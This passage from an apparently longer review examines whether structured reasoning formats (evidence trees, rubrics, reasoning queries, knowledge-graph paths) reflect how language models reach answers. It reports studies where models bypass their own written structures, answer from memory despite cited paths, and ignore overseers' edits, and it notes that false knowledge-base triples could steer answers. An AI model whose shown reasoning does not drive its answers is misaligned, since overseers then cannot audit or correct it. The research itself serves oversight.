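|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sentences needed | 99.0% | 51.5% | 35.3% |
| Those sentences plus 15 to 20 irrelevant ones | 89.1% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 25 sentences retrieved from a large collection | 39.9% | 7.4% | 2.9% |

Given the needed sentences, the model found most of the evidence but was much worse at connecting it. The scoring somewhat understates how well it made those connections. For example, a tree that went straight from sentences 1, 3 and 4 to the hypothesis would get full marks for leaves and none for steps, although the argument is valid. Human raters judged 58% of 50 trees from the easiest version of the task to be fully correct.

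Other failures were real. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside could see the one inside, which contradicts the answer it was supposed to support. Dalvi and colleagues also examined individual steps from imperfect trees. In 47% of the faulty steps, the conclusion didn't follow from the cited sentences because the model had used information from elsewhere in the input, which is a case of bypass within a single step.

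Later formats make sources easier to trace. *ARCHE* (2025), which concerns reasoning in scientific papers, starts every node of its tree with a coordinate. The fourth sentence of the text is (4,0,0), and (4,2,1) is the first point from the second reference cited in that sentence. Any added sentence gets (0,0,0), so an auditor can quickly find the nodes with no location in the text.

More recently, *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) tested five models, including Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Given a set of premises and a hypothesis, each model wrote a proof tree and then a verdict of true, false or uncertain. The models had little trouble with the format. A program checked that every cited support existed and that no step depended on itself through a loop. After one retry, only 2 of 4,085 runs still had an invalid tree.

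Writing the tree did little for accuracy on its own. On ProverQA, where the proofs take six to nine steps, the models' verdicts were right 65.0% of the time, the same as with chain-of-thought. The gain came from checking each step separately with a theorem prover, a program that tests whether a conclusion follows logically. When a model had answered "uncertain", the system used the steps that passed to try to prove the hypothesis true or false. This raised accuracy on ProverQA to 78.8%. Over four tests, it corrected 326 wrong answers and made 19 correct ones wrong.

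These checks give an overseer only limited evidence about the model's reasoning, though. If the model answers "true" or "false", the system keeps that answer even when the steps behind it fail the check. A failed check is also weak evidence of a mistake, because the prover checks a translation of the step into formal logic, and the translation may be wrong. Canoğlu and Qara do not assume that a step that passes faithfully describes how the model reached its answer.

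### Checklists, rubrics and reasoning queries

In schema-guided reasoning, the developer specifies a set of fields and the model fills them in before it gives a decision, whereas with triples or trees the model itself decides what to include. Somov and colleagues explain the appeal with two examples. A doctor who corrects one item of a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher who changes one line of a marking rubric, would expect the final decision to change accordingly. In their chemistry task, the rubric has six to eight true-or-false entries, each worth a set number of points. In their fact-checking task, the model answers between one and seven yes-or-no questions about a claim. Other schemas require a database query or a trace of a program's variables.

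An auditor can dispute a single entry. But an entry that contains only "true" gives the auditor little to examine, since it doesn't show what the model based it on. Some schemas therefore also require a reason.

Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) built one such design, *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, for Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents that follow guidelines of the form "when X, then Y". The model answers a fixed series of questions, some of which make it repeat an important instruction just before it has to apply it. Developers have a practical motive for using such designs, because free reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails* found evidence of this in tests of 15 models, with instructions as simple as mentioning a word three times.

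One guideline tells the agent to check the stock when a client asks for a drink. The model copies out the condition, explains whether it applies, and marks it true or false. It then records whether the agent has already done what the guideline requires and, if so, whether it should do so again. Finally, it scores the guideline's relevance from 1 to 10. A program activates the guideline if the score is at least 6. If the agent has followed the guideline before, the model must also have marked it for repetition. This decision rule uses only the score and that mark. The written reasons may influence the score the model generates, but the program doesn't check that the two agree.

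Karov and colleagues ran 87 test scenarios five times each with GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 90.2% of runs with the queries, 86.1% with chain-of-thought and 81.5% with no written reasoning. The lead over chain-of-thought was about 18 runs out of 435. It may be partly due to the prompts, since the worked examples for the queries included completed reasoning and those for chain-of-thought showed only the final response. The scenarios came from Parlant's own test suite.

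Whether the queries took fewer tokens than chain-of-thought depended on the task. The model wrote an average of 289 tokens with the queries and 405 with chain-of-thought when deciding which guidelines applied, but 596 and 330 when writing the reply to the customer. Karov and colleagues add that a designer can see exactly which query went wrong. That seems likely for a fixed list of fields, but their experiments measured how often the agent succeeded, not how often a reader found the fault.

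### What each form can hold

The more a form can express, the less a program can generally check. A triple has no obvious place for "unless" or "probably", but a program can follow a chain of triples without interpreting them. A tree can hold any statement that fits in a sentence, but a program can't test whether one sentence follows from another until both are translated into logic.

| Form | What it can express | What a program can check | What still needs judgment |
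|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | Relations between two things; conditions and degrees of certainty fit badly | Whether the names occur in the source and whether a chain connects the question to the answer | Whether the source supports each triple |
| Evidence tree | Full statements and the support for each | Whether cited inputs exist, whether any step is circular and, after translation, whether a step is valid | Whether the translation is right and the source sentences are true |
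| Checklist or rubric | Verdicts on points chosen in advance | Whether every entry is complete and what total or decision the entries imply | Whether each entry is correct |
| Reasoning queries | Verdicts with short reasons in prose | Whether every field is complete and what action the scores imply | Whether the reasons are sound and support the scores |

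## Does a knowledge graph from outside make the answer depend on the graph?

When a model extracts the triple (Velsund, located in, Norway) from a passage, an auditor has to read the passage to check it. If the triple comes from a stored knowledge graph, a program can look it up. Most research on this uses Freebase or Wikidata, two large public graphs of general facts. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2024) converts a model's free-form reasoning into graph paths after it is written, so that a program can look those up too.

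A model can't add a link to a stored graph to suit an answer it has already chosen, but it can still choose which links to show. A successful lookup proves only that the graph contains the link, and the link may be out of date or wrong.

### Writing only paths that exist

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, build the lookup into the writing itself. They use constrained decoding, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a required form. Here the required form is a path in the graph, and the system works as follows:

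1. A program starts from the entities named in the question and collects every path of up to two links.
2. It writes the paths out as text, splits them into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, which groups paths that begin the same way.
3. While the model writes a path, the program finds the tokens that continue at least one stored path and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. Once the path is complete, the program lifts the restriction and the model writes a candidate answer.
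5. A second, more general model reads ten such paths with their candidate answers and writes the final answer, also without restriction.

Suppose a graph holds these six triples about the invented film, and the program collects paths of up to three links:

```
(The Lantern Weir, directed by, Marta Oskeling)
(The Lantern Weir, filmed in, Portugal)
(Marta Oskeling, born in, Velsund)
(Marta Oskeling, studied in, Lisbon)
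(Velsund, located in, Norway)
(Lisbon, located in, Portugal)
```

If each name and each relation is a single token, and we leave out the option of ending the path early, the model has these choices:

| Last token written | Allowed next | Blocked, for example |
|---|---|---|
| The Lantern Weir | directed by, filmed in | born in |
| directed by | Marta Oskeling | Velsund |
| Marta Oskeling | born in, studied in | located in |
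| born in | Velsund | Lisbon |
| Velsund | located in | directed by |
| located in | Norway | Portugal |

The model can no longer write that Oskeling was born in Lisbon. But it can still choose "studied in" at the third step, continue to Lisbon and end at Portugal, which is the wrong answer even though every link on that path exists.

With X for the input, M for the path, made up of tokens m_1, m_2 and so on, and Y for the candidate answer, the method multiplies these terms:

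```
writing the path:     p(m_i | X, m_1 … m_(i−1)) × allowed(m_1 … m_i),   for every token i
writing the answer:   p(Y | X, M)
```

The function "allowed" is 1 if the tokens so far are the start of a stored path and 0 otherwise. It appears only in the first line, so it does nothing to prevent bypass in the second.

*Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies the restriction one triple at a time. The first triple must contain an entity from the question, and each later one must share an entity with the question or an earlier triple. In the paper's simplified example, a question about the film *Blue Hawaii*, the model could follow the title with only two relations, one leading to the film's actors and one to its filming locations. It chose the locations, which suited the question. The restriction doesn't apply to the final answer or to any comments the model writes between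 triples. The prompt contains the whole graph prepared for the question, so the model could read the answer there without following its own chain of triples.

### What the restriction guarantees

Li and colleagues tested the restriction on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using the multi-hop dataset by Ho and colleagues. It eliminated triples that didn't exist in the graph or didn't connect to the chain, which made up 11% to 20% of all triples without the restriction. Accuracy rose by two to three percentage points.

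Li and colleagues also compared the chains with reference paths, which tests whether the links were the right ones. Even with the restriction, the F1 score for matching triples was only 69% to 80%. Gemma 2 9B extracted the graphs for this dataset from passages, so a triple could be in the graph without being true to its source.

A path can exist in the graph without establishing what the question asks, as an example from Luo and colleagues shows. Asked who Niall Ferguson's wife is, the model went from Ferguson to his child Thomas, and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but the path shows only that the two have a child together. The same reasoning would give the wrong answer for many divorced parents.

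Whether the model used the path at all is harder to establish. Luo and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when its path exists in the graph, but a path can exist there without the answer depending on it. They tested their system with and without the restriction on WebQSP, a set of fairly simple questions about Freebase, and on the harder ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). Without the restriction, only 62.4% of the correct answers on WebQSP and 48.1% on CWQ came with a path that existed. Accuracy fell on WebQSP but hardly changed on CWQ, so many of the correct answers on CWQ can't have needed a correct path.

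In one case without the restriction, the model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Its path gave his birthplace as Tampa, but it answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is right. An auditor can see that this answer didn't come from the path. With the restriction, the path and the answer both gave Mobile. The model may have begun to use its path, or it may still have answered from memory, and an auditor can't tell which from the fact that they match.

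The second model adds to the uncertainty. When Luo and colleagues left it out, precision on WebQSP fell from 80.0% to 58.0%, so it evidently does much of the choosing among the candidates. A reader who has all ten paths still doesn't know which of them, if any, decided the answer.

### Answers the model already knows

A serious problem with these tests is that models can answer from memory, because the questions concern well-known people and places. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Foresight-over-Graph* that GPT-4o answered 58% to 66% of WebQSP questions correctly with no graph, depending on the prompt. Their graph search raised this to 92%. The graph clearly helps, but for most of the questions a correct answer is no evidence that the model consulted it. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) notes that a test without the graph doesn't settle which answers were memorised either. Li and colleagues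 removed questions whose graph lacked the answer, because the models answered those from what they already knew.

Invented facts give a cleaner comparison because models can't have learned them in training. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.2, with and without a graph containing 24 textbook facts about diseases and drugs and 80 fictional ones. On the textbook facts, all four scored 100% either way. On the fictional ones, they scored 100% with the graph and 22% to 33% without it, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

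Models can therefore use a graph when they have no other source. On the textbook facts, the test can't distinguish a model that reads the graph from one that ignores it. A lookup program with no language model, which can only answer from the graph, also scored 100% on both kinds of fact.

Using recent facts doesn't rule out sources other than the graph. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru asked about 13 drugs approved in 2026, too late to appear in most of the models' training data, and the models still got about 84% right with no graph. Drug names often reveal the type of drug, and the models could work out the use from that.

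A graph that contradicts what the model already knows causes a different problem. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on questions that require two links, one of which was changed in the context. The models often ignored the change, or relied so heavily on the changed context that they failed to use what they knew for the rest of the question.

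*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests dependence another way, by deleting links from the graph while keeping the question and the correct answer fixed. Deleting links next to the answer lowered scores the most. Deleting links around the entity in the question often didn't lower them, and sometimes raised them. A program that starts at that entity and follows a chain of links would stop if the first one were missing. Systems that still answer may be picking a likely answer from the links that remain, though some of the deleted links were probably never on the path.

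### Running the path as a query

The model's memory has less influence if a program fetches the answer. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) have the model choose a chain of relations, and the system turns the chain into a database query and runs it.

Their main example is the question of which American directors have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar. One chain goes from the award to its winners and on to the directors they worked with. A second checks each director's nationality. Earlier systems explored the graph one entity at a time and kept only a few at each step, so they might reduce 97 winning actors to three. They also left conditions such as nationality to the model, which might produce the wrong answer from memory, for example that Tom Hooper, who is British, is American.

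Queries can fail, and the system then falls back on the model. If only the second chain fails, the model filters the list of directors from memory. If the first fails, the model answers the whole question unaided. Liu and colleagues record which of these happened and give each answer a weight:

| How the system reached the answer | Weight |
|---|---|
| Entirely by running queries on the graph | 1 |
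| Partly from the graph, with the model inferring the rest | 0.5 |
| From the model's memory | 0 |

The grounding score is the average weight as a percentage. The next table gives results with GPT-4.1-mini. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph are two of the earlier systems that explore entity by entity.

| Method | WebQSP: answer F1 | WebQSP: grounding | CWQ: answer F1 | CWQ: grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
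| Chain-of-thought, no graph | 46.4 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

With DeepSeek-V3.1, Chain-of-Relations scored 86.1 and 74.2 for grounding. On 500 CWQ questions with an explicit condition, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini raised grounding from 61.9 to 77.3 but F1 only from 62.3 to 65.1. When Liu and colleagues removed the second chain and let GPT-4.1-mini judge the conditions itself, grounding on CWQ fell from 69.1 to 49.8 and F1 from 57.8 to 52.0.

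One question asked which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". The other three methods answered "University of Washington", which is not a team. Chain-of-Relations found eight teams, then ran a query on the fight song and returned Washington Huskies football, and an auditor can rerun both steps.

Answers with a weight of 1 depend on the graph by construction, which constrained decoding does not guarantee. The average is harder to interpret. A score of 69.1 could mean that 69.1% of answers came from queries and the rest from memory, or that 38.2% came from queries and the model partly inferred all the others. Liu and colleagues also multiply grounding by F1, but the product of two averages can't show whether the grounded answers were the correct ones. The model also still chooses the relations, so a query may run without error but look up the wrong relation.

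### What happens when the graph is wrong

Most systems put triples in the model's prompt and leave the answer to the model. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested this in 16 experiments totalling 30,841 trials, using six models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered 125 questions about Wikidata, usually with a subgraph of 50 triples that contained the path the benchmark's own query follows, along with other real facts about nearby entities.

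A strict prompt required the model to use only the facts provided and to list the triples it had used after its answer. A permissive prompt allowed it to add its own knowledge and set no format. Canedo used the triples from another question as the wrong subgraph. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1, based on how many words the answer shares with the correct one.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
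|---|---|---|
| Correct subgraph | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Wrong subgraph | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not run |

When a third prompt told models given no facts to answer as best they could, they scored 0.299. The strict instruction therefore keeps most remembered answers out of the output when the facts are missing. That is useful to an overseer, but it doesn't prove that memory plays no part when the facts are present. A model might still answer from memory once it finds a triple that matches what it remembers.

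The permissive score of 0.231 with a wrong subgraph comes almost entirely from memory. The models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. A company using a private graph shouldn't expect even 0.231, because its models will have memorized few of the facts in that graph.

Canedo concludes that models do not notice a wrong subgraph and give no sign that the facts are unsuitable. However, the experiments scored answers and cited triples, not warnings, and Canedo attributes the near-zero strict score to models declining to answer, so it is unclear how often a user would see that something was wrong. Canedo argues that developers should restrict write access to a knowledge base as carefully as they protect the prompt. False triples can change an answer without containing any suspicious instruction. The recommendation is a precaution, since the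 experiments used irrelevant triples and did not test ones designed to mislead.

### Evidence before the answer

Under the strict prompt, the model commits to an answer before giving evidence. Canedo ran another 1,500 trials with the evidence first. The evidence score, the share of cited triples that match the supplied subgraph, rose by 0.028, while the answer score fell by 0.021.

Both changes are small, but they give some reason to doubt that citing evidence first makes models reason better from it. The evidence score has the same limitation as constrained decoding, because a cited triple can be in the subgraph without having influenced the answer. The order may matter less for GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, because both do hidden reasoning before they write a visible response and may already have chosen the answer.

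Canedo's other experiments changed how the facts reached the model:

| Change | Effect on answer score |
|---|---|
| Replacing the triples around the answer path with unrelated ones | +0.003 |
| Scattering the path's triples instead of keeping them together | no measurable effect |
| Supplying 200 triples instead of 50 | +0.007 |
| Telling the model to think step by step | −0.020 on two-link questions, −0.043 on three-link questions |
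| Supplying only the correct triples for one step at a time | 0.520, against 0.578 with the full subgraph |

The first row, from four of the models, is the best evidence here that they use the path itself. They answered just as well when about half the triples were irrelevant, and the result held for questions they couldn't answer without a graph. But the evidence score fell from 0.914 to 0.888, so citations can get worse while the answers stay the same. Canedo also compared seven ways of writing triples. Five scored between 0.580 and 0.589, and the two that gave relations only as code numbers scored about 0.50. The Turtle format had the highest answer score and the lowest evidence score.

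### How far Canedo's results reach

Canedo withdrew an early finding which suggested that a graph harms answers to questions needing three or four links. The analysis had compared the strict prompt with a graph to a freer prompt without one, and the difference in prompts caused much of the difference in scores. With the strict prompt on both sides, the graph raised scores by 0.809 on one-link questions, 0.521 on two-link questions and 0.268 on three-link questions. The gain of 0.147 on four-link questions was not statistically significant, with only 12 questions.

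Even this decline can't be attributed to harder reasoning, because all the questions with one or two links came from one benchmark and all the longer ones from another. The subgraph also contained the full answer for 76 of the 82 shorter questions but only 16 of the 43 longer ones. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, the subgraph held facts about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond.

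It is also unknown how much, if at all, the strict instruction lowers scores when the facts are correct. The two prompts produce answers in different formats, and the scoring program reads one more reliably than the other. The strict prompt appeared to lower scores by 0.045 when the program's backup method for reading free-form answers was on, and to raise them by 0.039 when it was off. Both differences were statistically significant, so the gap between 0.579 and 0.627 in the table is not reliable evidence of the instruction's effect.

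The prompts also differed between the tests with a wrong subgraph and those with none, so the apparent loss of 0.068 from having a wrong subgraph may partly reflect the prompts too. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini scored higher with the wrong subgraph. Canedo replaced whole subgraphs or the material around the path, but never changed just one link on the path to see whether the answer would change to match.

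## If the structure is edited, does the answer change with it?

Somov and colleagues made the single edits that Canedo's experiments lacked, and made them to structures that the models had written themselves.

### Why the tasks need a decision rule

In every task Somov and colleagues chose, the decision rule C assigns exactly one answer, C(M*), to an edited structure M*. A tester can therefore check whether the model's answer changed after the edit and whether it changed to C(M*).

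In one task, the model grades chemistry answers against a checklist, and the grade is the number of entries marked true. In a worked example, Qwen 3 8B graded a student's explanation of why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. It marked seven of the eight entries true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one of the true entries to false, and the model answered 6, the only grade that fits the edited checklist. If it had answered 7 again, it would not have followed the edit, and if it had answered 5, it would have reacted to the edit but added up wrongly.

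The software places the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply, followed by the words "Final grade (0-8):", so the model writes only the number. It can't object to the edit or reassess the student's answer in writing. *Project Ariadne* (2026) proposes a looser test for agents, in which the tester changes one reasoning step and the agent rewrites every step after it.

### Two scores, worked out on ten cases

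F_ID (ID for "in-distribution") is the share of cases in which the model's first answer, Y, matches its unedited structure. F_Strong is the share in which Y matches the unedited structure and the second answer, Y*, matches the edited one.

```
F_ID     = (1/N) × Σ 1[ C(M_i) = Y_i ]
F_Strong = (1/N) × Σ 1[ C(M_i) = Y_i  and  C(M*_i) = Y*_i ]
```

N is the number of cases, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Of the ten cases below, cases 1 and 9 are worked examples from Somov and colleagues, and the other eight are invented.

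| Case | Own checklist adds up to | First answer | Edited checklist adds up to | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first answer matches in cases 1 to 8, so F_ID is 0.8. Both answers match only in cases 1 to 4, so F_Strong is 0.4, a gap of 40 percentage points. Somov and colleagues treat such a gap as a sign that a model looks consistent but doesn't rely on its structure. They also report a third score, F_OOD ("out-of-distribution"), which is based only on the second answer. It is 0.5 here because the second answer also matches in case 9.

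F_Strong does not distinguish between different kinds of failure. In cases 5 to 7, the model repeats its old answer, as it would if it were bypassing the checklist. In case 8, it lowers the grade, but to the wrong number. In case 9, it follows the edit perfectly but still fails because its first answer didn't match its first checklist. Somov and colleagues describe that first checklist as supporting a grade of 6, but it has only four true entries, so the model had miscounted.

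### Four tasks and two kinds of edit

| Task | Input | Structure the model writes | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | A chemistry question and a student's answer | Checklist of 6 to 8 true-or-false entries | Flip entries | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | A claim, with questions and explanations | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 questions | Flip answers | 178 |
| TabFact (table queries) | A statement and a table | A query that tests the statement | Swap columns or operators | 1,252 |
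| CRUXEval (code traces) | A short Python function and an input value | The value of each variable, line by line | Change a value | 788 |

The rule C isn't equally clear to the model in all four. It is explicit in the grading prompt. Under the fact-checking instructions, the model must base its verdict on the checklist, but there is no explanation of how a mixture of yes and no answers becomes "Supported" or "Refuted", so the model has to work that out from the examples in the prompt. In the code task, the model needs the function as well as the trace. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input x, stores the result as y and returns y × 2. For an input of 3, the trace records y = 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the trace to y = 7, so the output should be 14. The model has to look at the code to see that it must double y, but it can also use the code to recompute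 the original answer of 8.

The twelve models were six Qwen 3 models (1.7 to 235 billion parameters), three Llama 3 models (3, 8 and 70 billion), two Falcon 3 models (3 and 7 billion) and Gemma 2 2B.

If the model's structure was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, and if it was right, they corrupted it so that it implied a different answer. Corrections are closer to what an overseer would do, such as a teacher fixing a mistake in a rubric. Corruptions are a test that nobody would run in ordinary use.

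### How far the answers followed

The averages below cover all twelve models, and the gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Task | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap between F_ID and F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 points |
| Table queries | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 points |
| Code traces | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 points |

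Somov and colleagues put the three larger gaps at around 18 to 23 points. They conclude that a structure influences models as context, but that models do not reliably derive the answer from it.

Models matched their own table queries only 29% of the time, which left little room for the match rate to fall, so the small gap on this task is not a sign of faithfulness. Llama 3.2 3B had no gap because it scored 0.00 throughout. A query returns either true or false, so even a model that guessed would match about half the time. The 29% score probably means that many of the queries didn't run or that the scoring program couldn't read them.

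Another weakness of the gap is that F_Strong requires two matches and F_ID only one, so F_Strong will be lower even for a model that treats edited and unedited structures alike. If a model adds up a checklist correctly 80% of the time and its errors are random, it will get two checklists right 64% of the time, which produces a 16-point gap without any bypass. Comparing F_ID with F_OOD avoids this problem because each requires one match.

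By this comparison, the average on grading falls only from 0.63 to 0.58, and the figure for Qwen 3 32B rises from 0.85 to 0.86. Most of the 18-point gap could therefore be ordinary miscounting. On fact-checking and code traces, the average falls by about 15 points, so something about the edited structures did make a difference there.

The clearest case is Qwen 3 on code traces:

| Model | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong |
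|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The largest Qwen model's answer agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but its answers both before and after the edit matched the trace in only 16%. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation for the drop, because this model was the best at predicting outputs. Somov and colleagues think that strong coding models work out the result from the function and ignore the trace. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, since Llama 3.1 70B's was far smaller. The unusual prompt doesn't explain it either, because the same Qwen model's answers matched 83% of the edited checklists in the grading task.

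That model's fact-checking scores are less reliable. Its accuracy was 40% under the ordinary prompt and 0% under the most forceful one. Guessing between two verdicts would give about 50%, so the score of zero suggests that the program wasn't parsing the model's answers properly.

### Corruptions and corrections

Somov and colleagues found that models followed corruptions more often than corrections. The difference was largest on grading and table queries and also appeared on code traces, but the two rates were nearly equal on fact-checking. If this holds generally, it is a problem for oversight, because people are allowed to edit the structure so that they can correct wrong answers, and those edits would work less often than edits that make a right answer wrong.

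But the two edits went to different cases. Corrections went to cases where the model had got the structure wrong, which will tend to be harder. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much results can differ between problems a model gets right and those it gets wrong. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, then repeated each problem with one intermediate value changed and checked whether the new answer was right for the changed problem. GLM-5.3 originally solved 51.5% of the 1,000 problems. It followed 58.1% of the changes on those problems and 50.7% overall, which implies about 43% on the problems it had failed. All four models with imperfect accuracy followed changes more often on problems they had originally solved, though for two of them the difference was small enough to be chance.

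Pan and Pan edited the problem rather than the model's own reasoning, so their figures don't transfer directly. But they show that a 15-point difference can arise even when every case receives the same kind of edit. The asymmetry that Somov and colleagues found may therefore depend more on which cases were hard than on whether the edit was true. To find out, someone would have to apply both true and false edits to the same cases.

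### Is a model right to reject a false edit?

In the edited code trace, the function sets y to x + 1 and x is 3, but the trace gives y as 7. A competent programmer would conclude that the trace was wrong and answer 8, which F_Strong would count as a failure. It would also fail a fact-checker who trusted the evidence over an edited checklist that contradicted it. Somov and colleagues accept that a model may take an edit for an inconsistency in the prompt, since their standard prompt doesn't mention that anyone might change the structure.

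The objection is reasonable for corruptions, but it doesn't cover corrections. A correction agrees with the input, so a model that trusted the input over the structure should still reach the right answer. If sensible rejection of false edits explained most of the failures, models would match corrections more often than corruptions, but they matched them less often. This isn't decisive, because the corrected cases were harder. A model that couldn't fill in the checklist properly may also misjudge the student's answer when it ignores the checklist.

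A more direct check is to tell the model about the edits, and Somov and colleagues wrote two longer prompts for this. One explained that an outsider might have altered the structure and told the model to follow the structure if it conflicted with the original context. The other told the model to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even against common sense.

The effect of the stronger prompt varied widely between models. On fact-checking, it raised F_Strong from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen 3 32B, from 0.46 to 0.65 for Qwen 3 14B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama 3.1 70B, but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen 3 8B. Across the twelve models, the average rose by about 6 points on fact-checking and 3 on grading. Somov and colleagues call the improvements limited, which is fair for the averages but understates the gains for the three larger models. Those models seem to have failed on fact-checking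 in good part because they reasonably followed the evidence over the edited structure, which they stopped doing when told to.

On code traces, the largest Qwen model's F_Strong stayed at about 0.15 under every prompt. The model must have had the information that edits were possible, but its answers still didn't fit the trace. Not following an edit at first may have been reasonable, but an overseer who relied on editing that model's trace would mostly fail to change its output.

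### Training a model to follow its structure

Somov and colleagues also trained Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In each pair, the preferred response agreed with the edited structure and the rejected one kept the original answer.

| Model and task | F_ID before → after | F_Strong before → after |
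|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, grading | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| Qwen 3 8B, fact-checking | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| Qwen 3 8B, table queries | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Qwen 3 8B, code traces | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grading | 0.35 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fact-checking | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, table queries | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
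| Llama 3.1 8B, code traces | 0.32 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

F_Strong rose in seven of the eight rows, a better record than with the prompts. Some of that rise reflects answers that fit the structure more often in general, whether or not it was edited. Qwen's large gain on grading came with a similarly large gain in F_ID, and the gap between the two went from 11 points to 13. The model had learned to make its grade fit its checklist, and it did this with edited checklists about as well, relative to its own, as it had before. Llama's gain on code traces looks more like a real improvement in following edits, but its F_Strong there had a standard deviation of 0.14 over three training runs.

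On fact-checking, Qwen's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and its verdict fitted its own checklist in 93% of cases. Yet it was no more likely than before to give a verdict that fitted both its own checklist and the edited one. This should worry anyone who audits by comparing checklists with verdicts, because they would have seen a much improved model but had no more power to change its verdicts. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) has since used F_Strong on models trained to write executable graphs, where reward-based training raised it from 21.4% to 40.2% on a mathematics test.

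### Handing the structure to a tool

In the third remedy, the model no longer works out the answer. It writes the checklist, query or trace, then copies it into a call to a program, which applies C. Editing what the model wrote tests whether it copies the edited version or its original.

The model nearly always copied the edited structure. Somov and colleagues tested eight models, and the remaining gap was below 3 points in most combinations of model and task. The exceptions were mainly small models that had trouble writing the call, such as Gemma 2 2B, which still had a gap of 26 points on grading.

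The size of this improvement is less certain. For fact-checking, the discussion of the tool gives starting gaps of 63 points for Qwen 3 8B and 62 for Qwen 3 1.7B, but the main results table gives 41 and 17. With the tool, the gaps on that task were at most 3 points, so it helped whichever starting figures are correct, but the larger ones are too doubtful to quote.

The result also has more than one possible explanation. Somov and colleagues introduced the tool to separate poor arithmetic from bypass, and they conclude that the gap is largely due to computation. But the tool can't separate the two, because it prevents both. The model only has to copy, so it doesn't do the arithmetic and can't write an answer it read off the input. For code traces, Somov and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the models had been actively bypassing the trace, and the Qwen scores support that conclusion.

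The accuracy results are another hint that the models bypass their own queries. On table queries, the twelve models were right 49% of the time when they wrote the verdict themselves and 28% of the time when the program computed it from their query. Some of that drop may come from badly written calls. The rest would be cases where the model wrote a faulty query but still reached the right verdict without relying on it.

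F_Strong counts all wrong answers alike, but an experimenter could separate the explanations by checking whether each wrong answer after an edit matches the model's earlier answer. If it does, the model probably bypassed the structure. If it doesn't, the model probably used the structure but made a mistake.

### When the model has room to think

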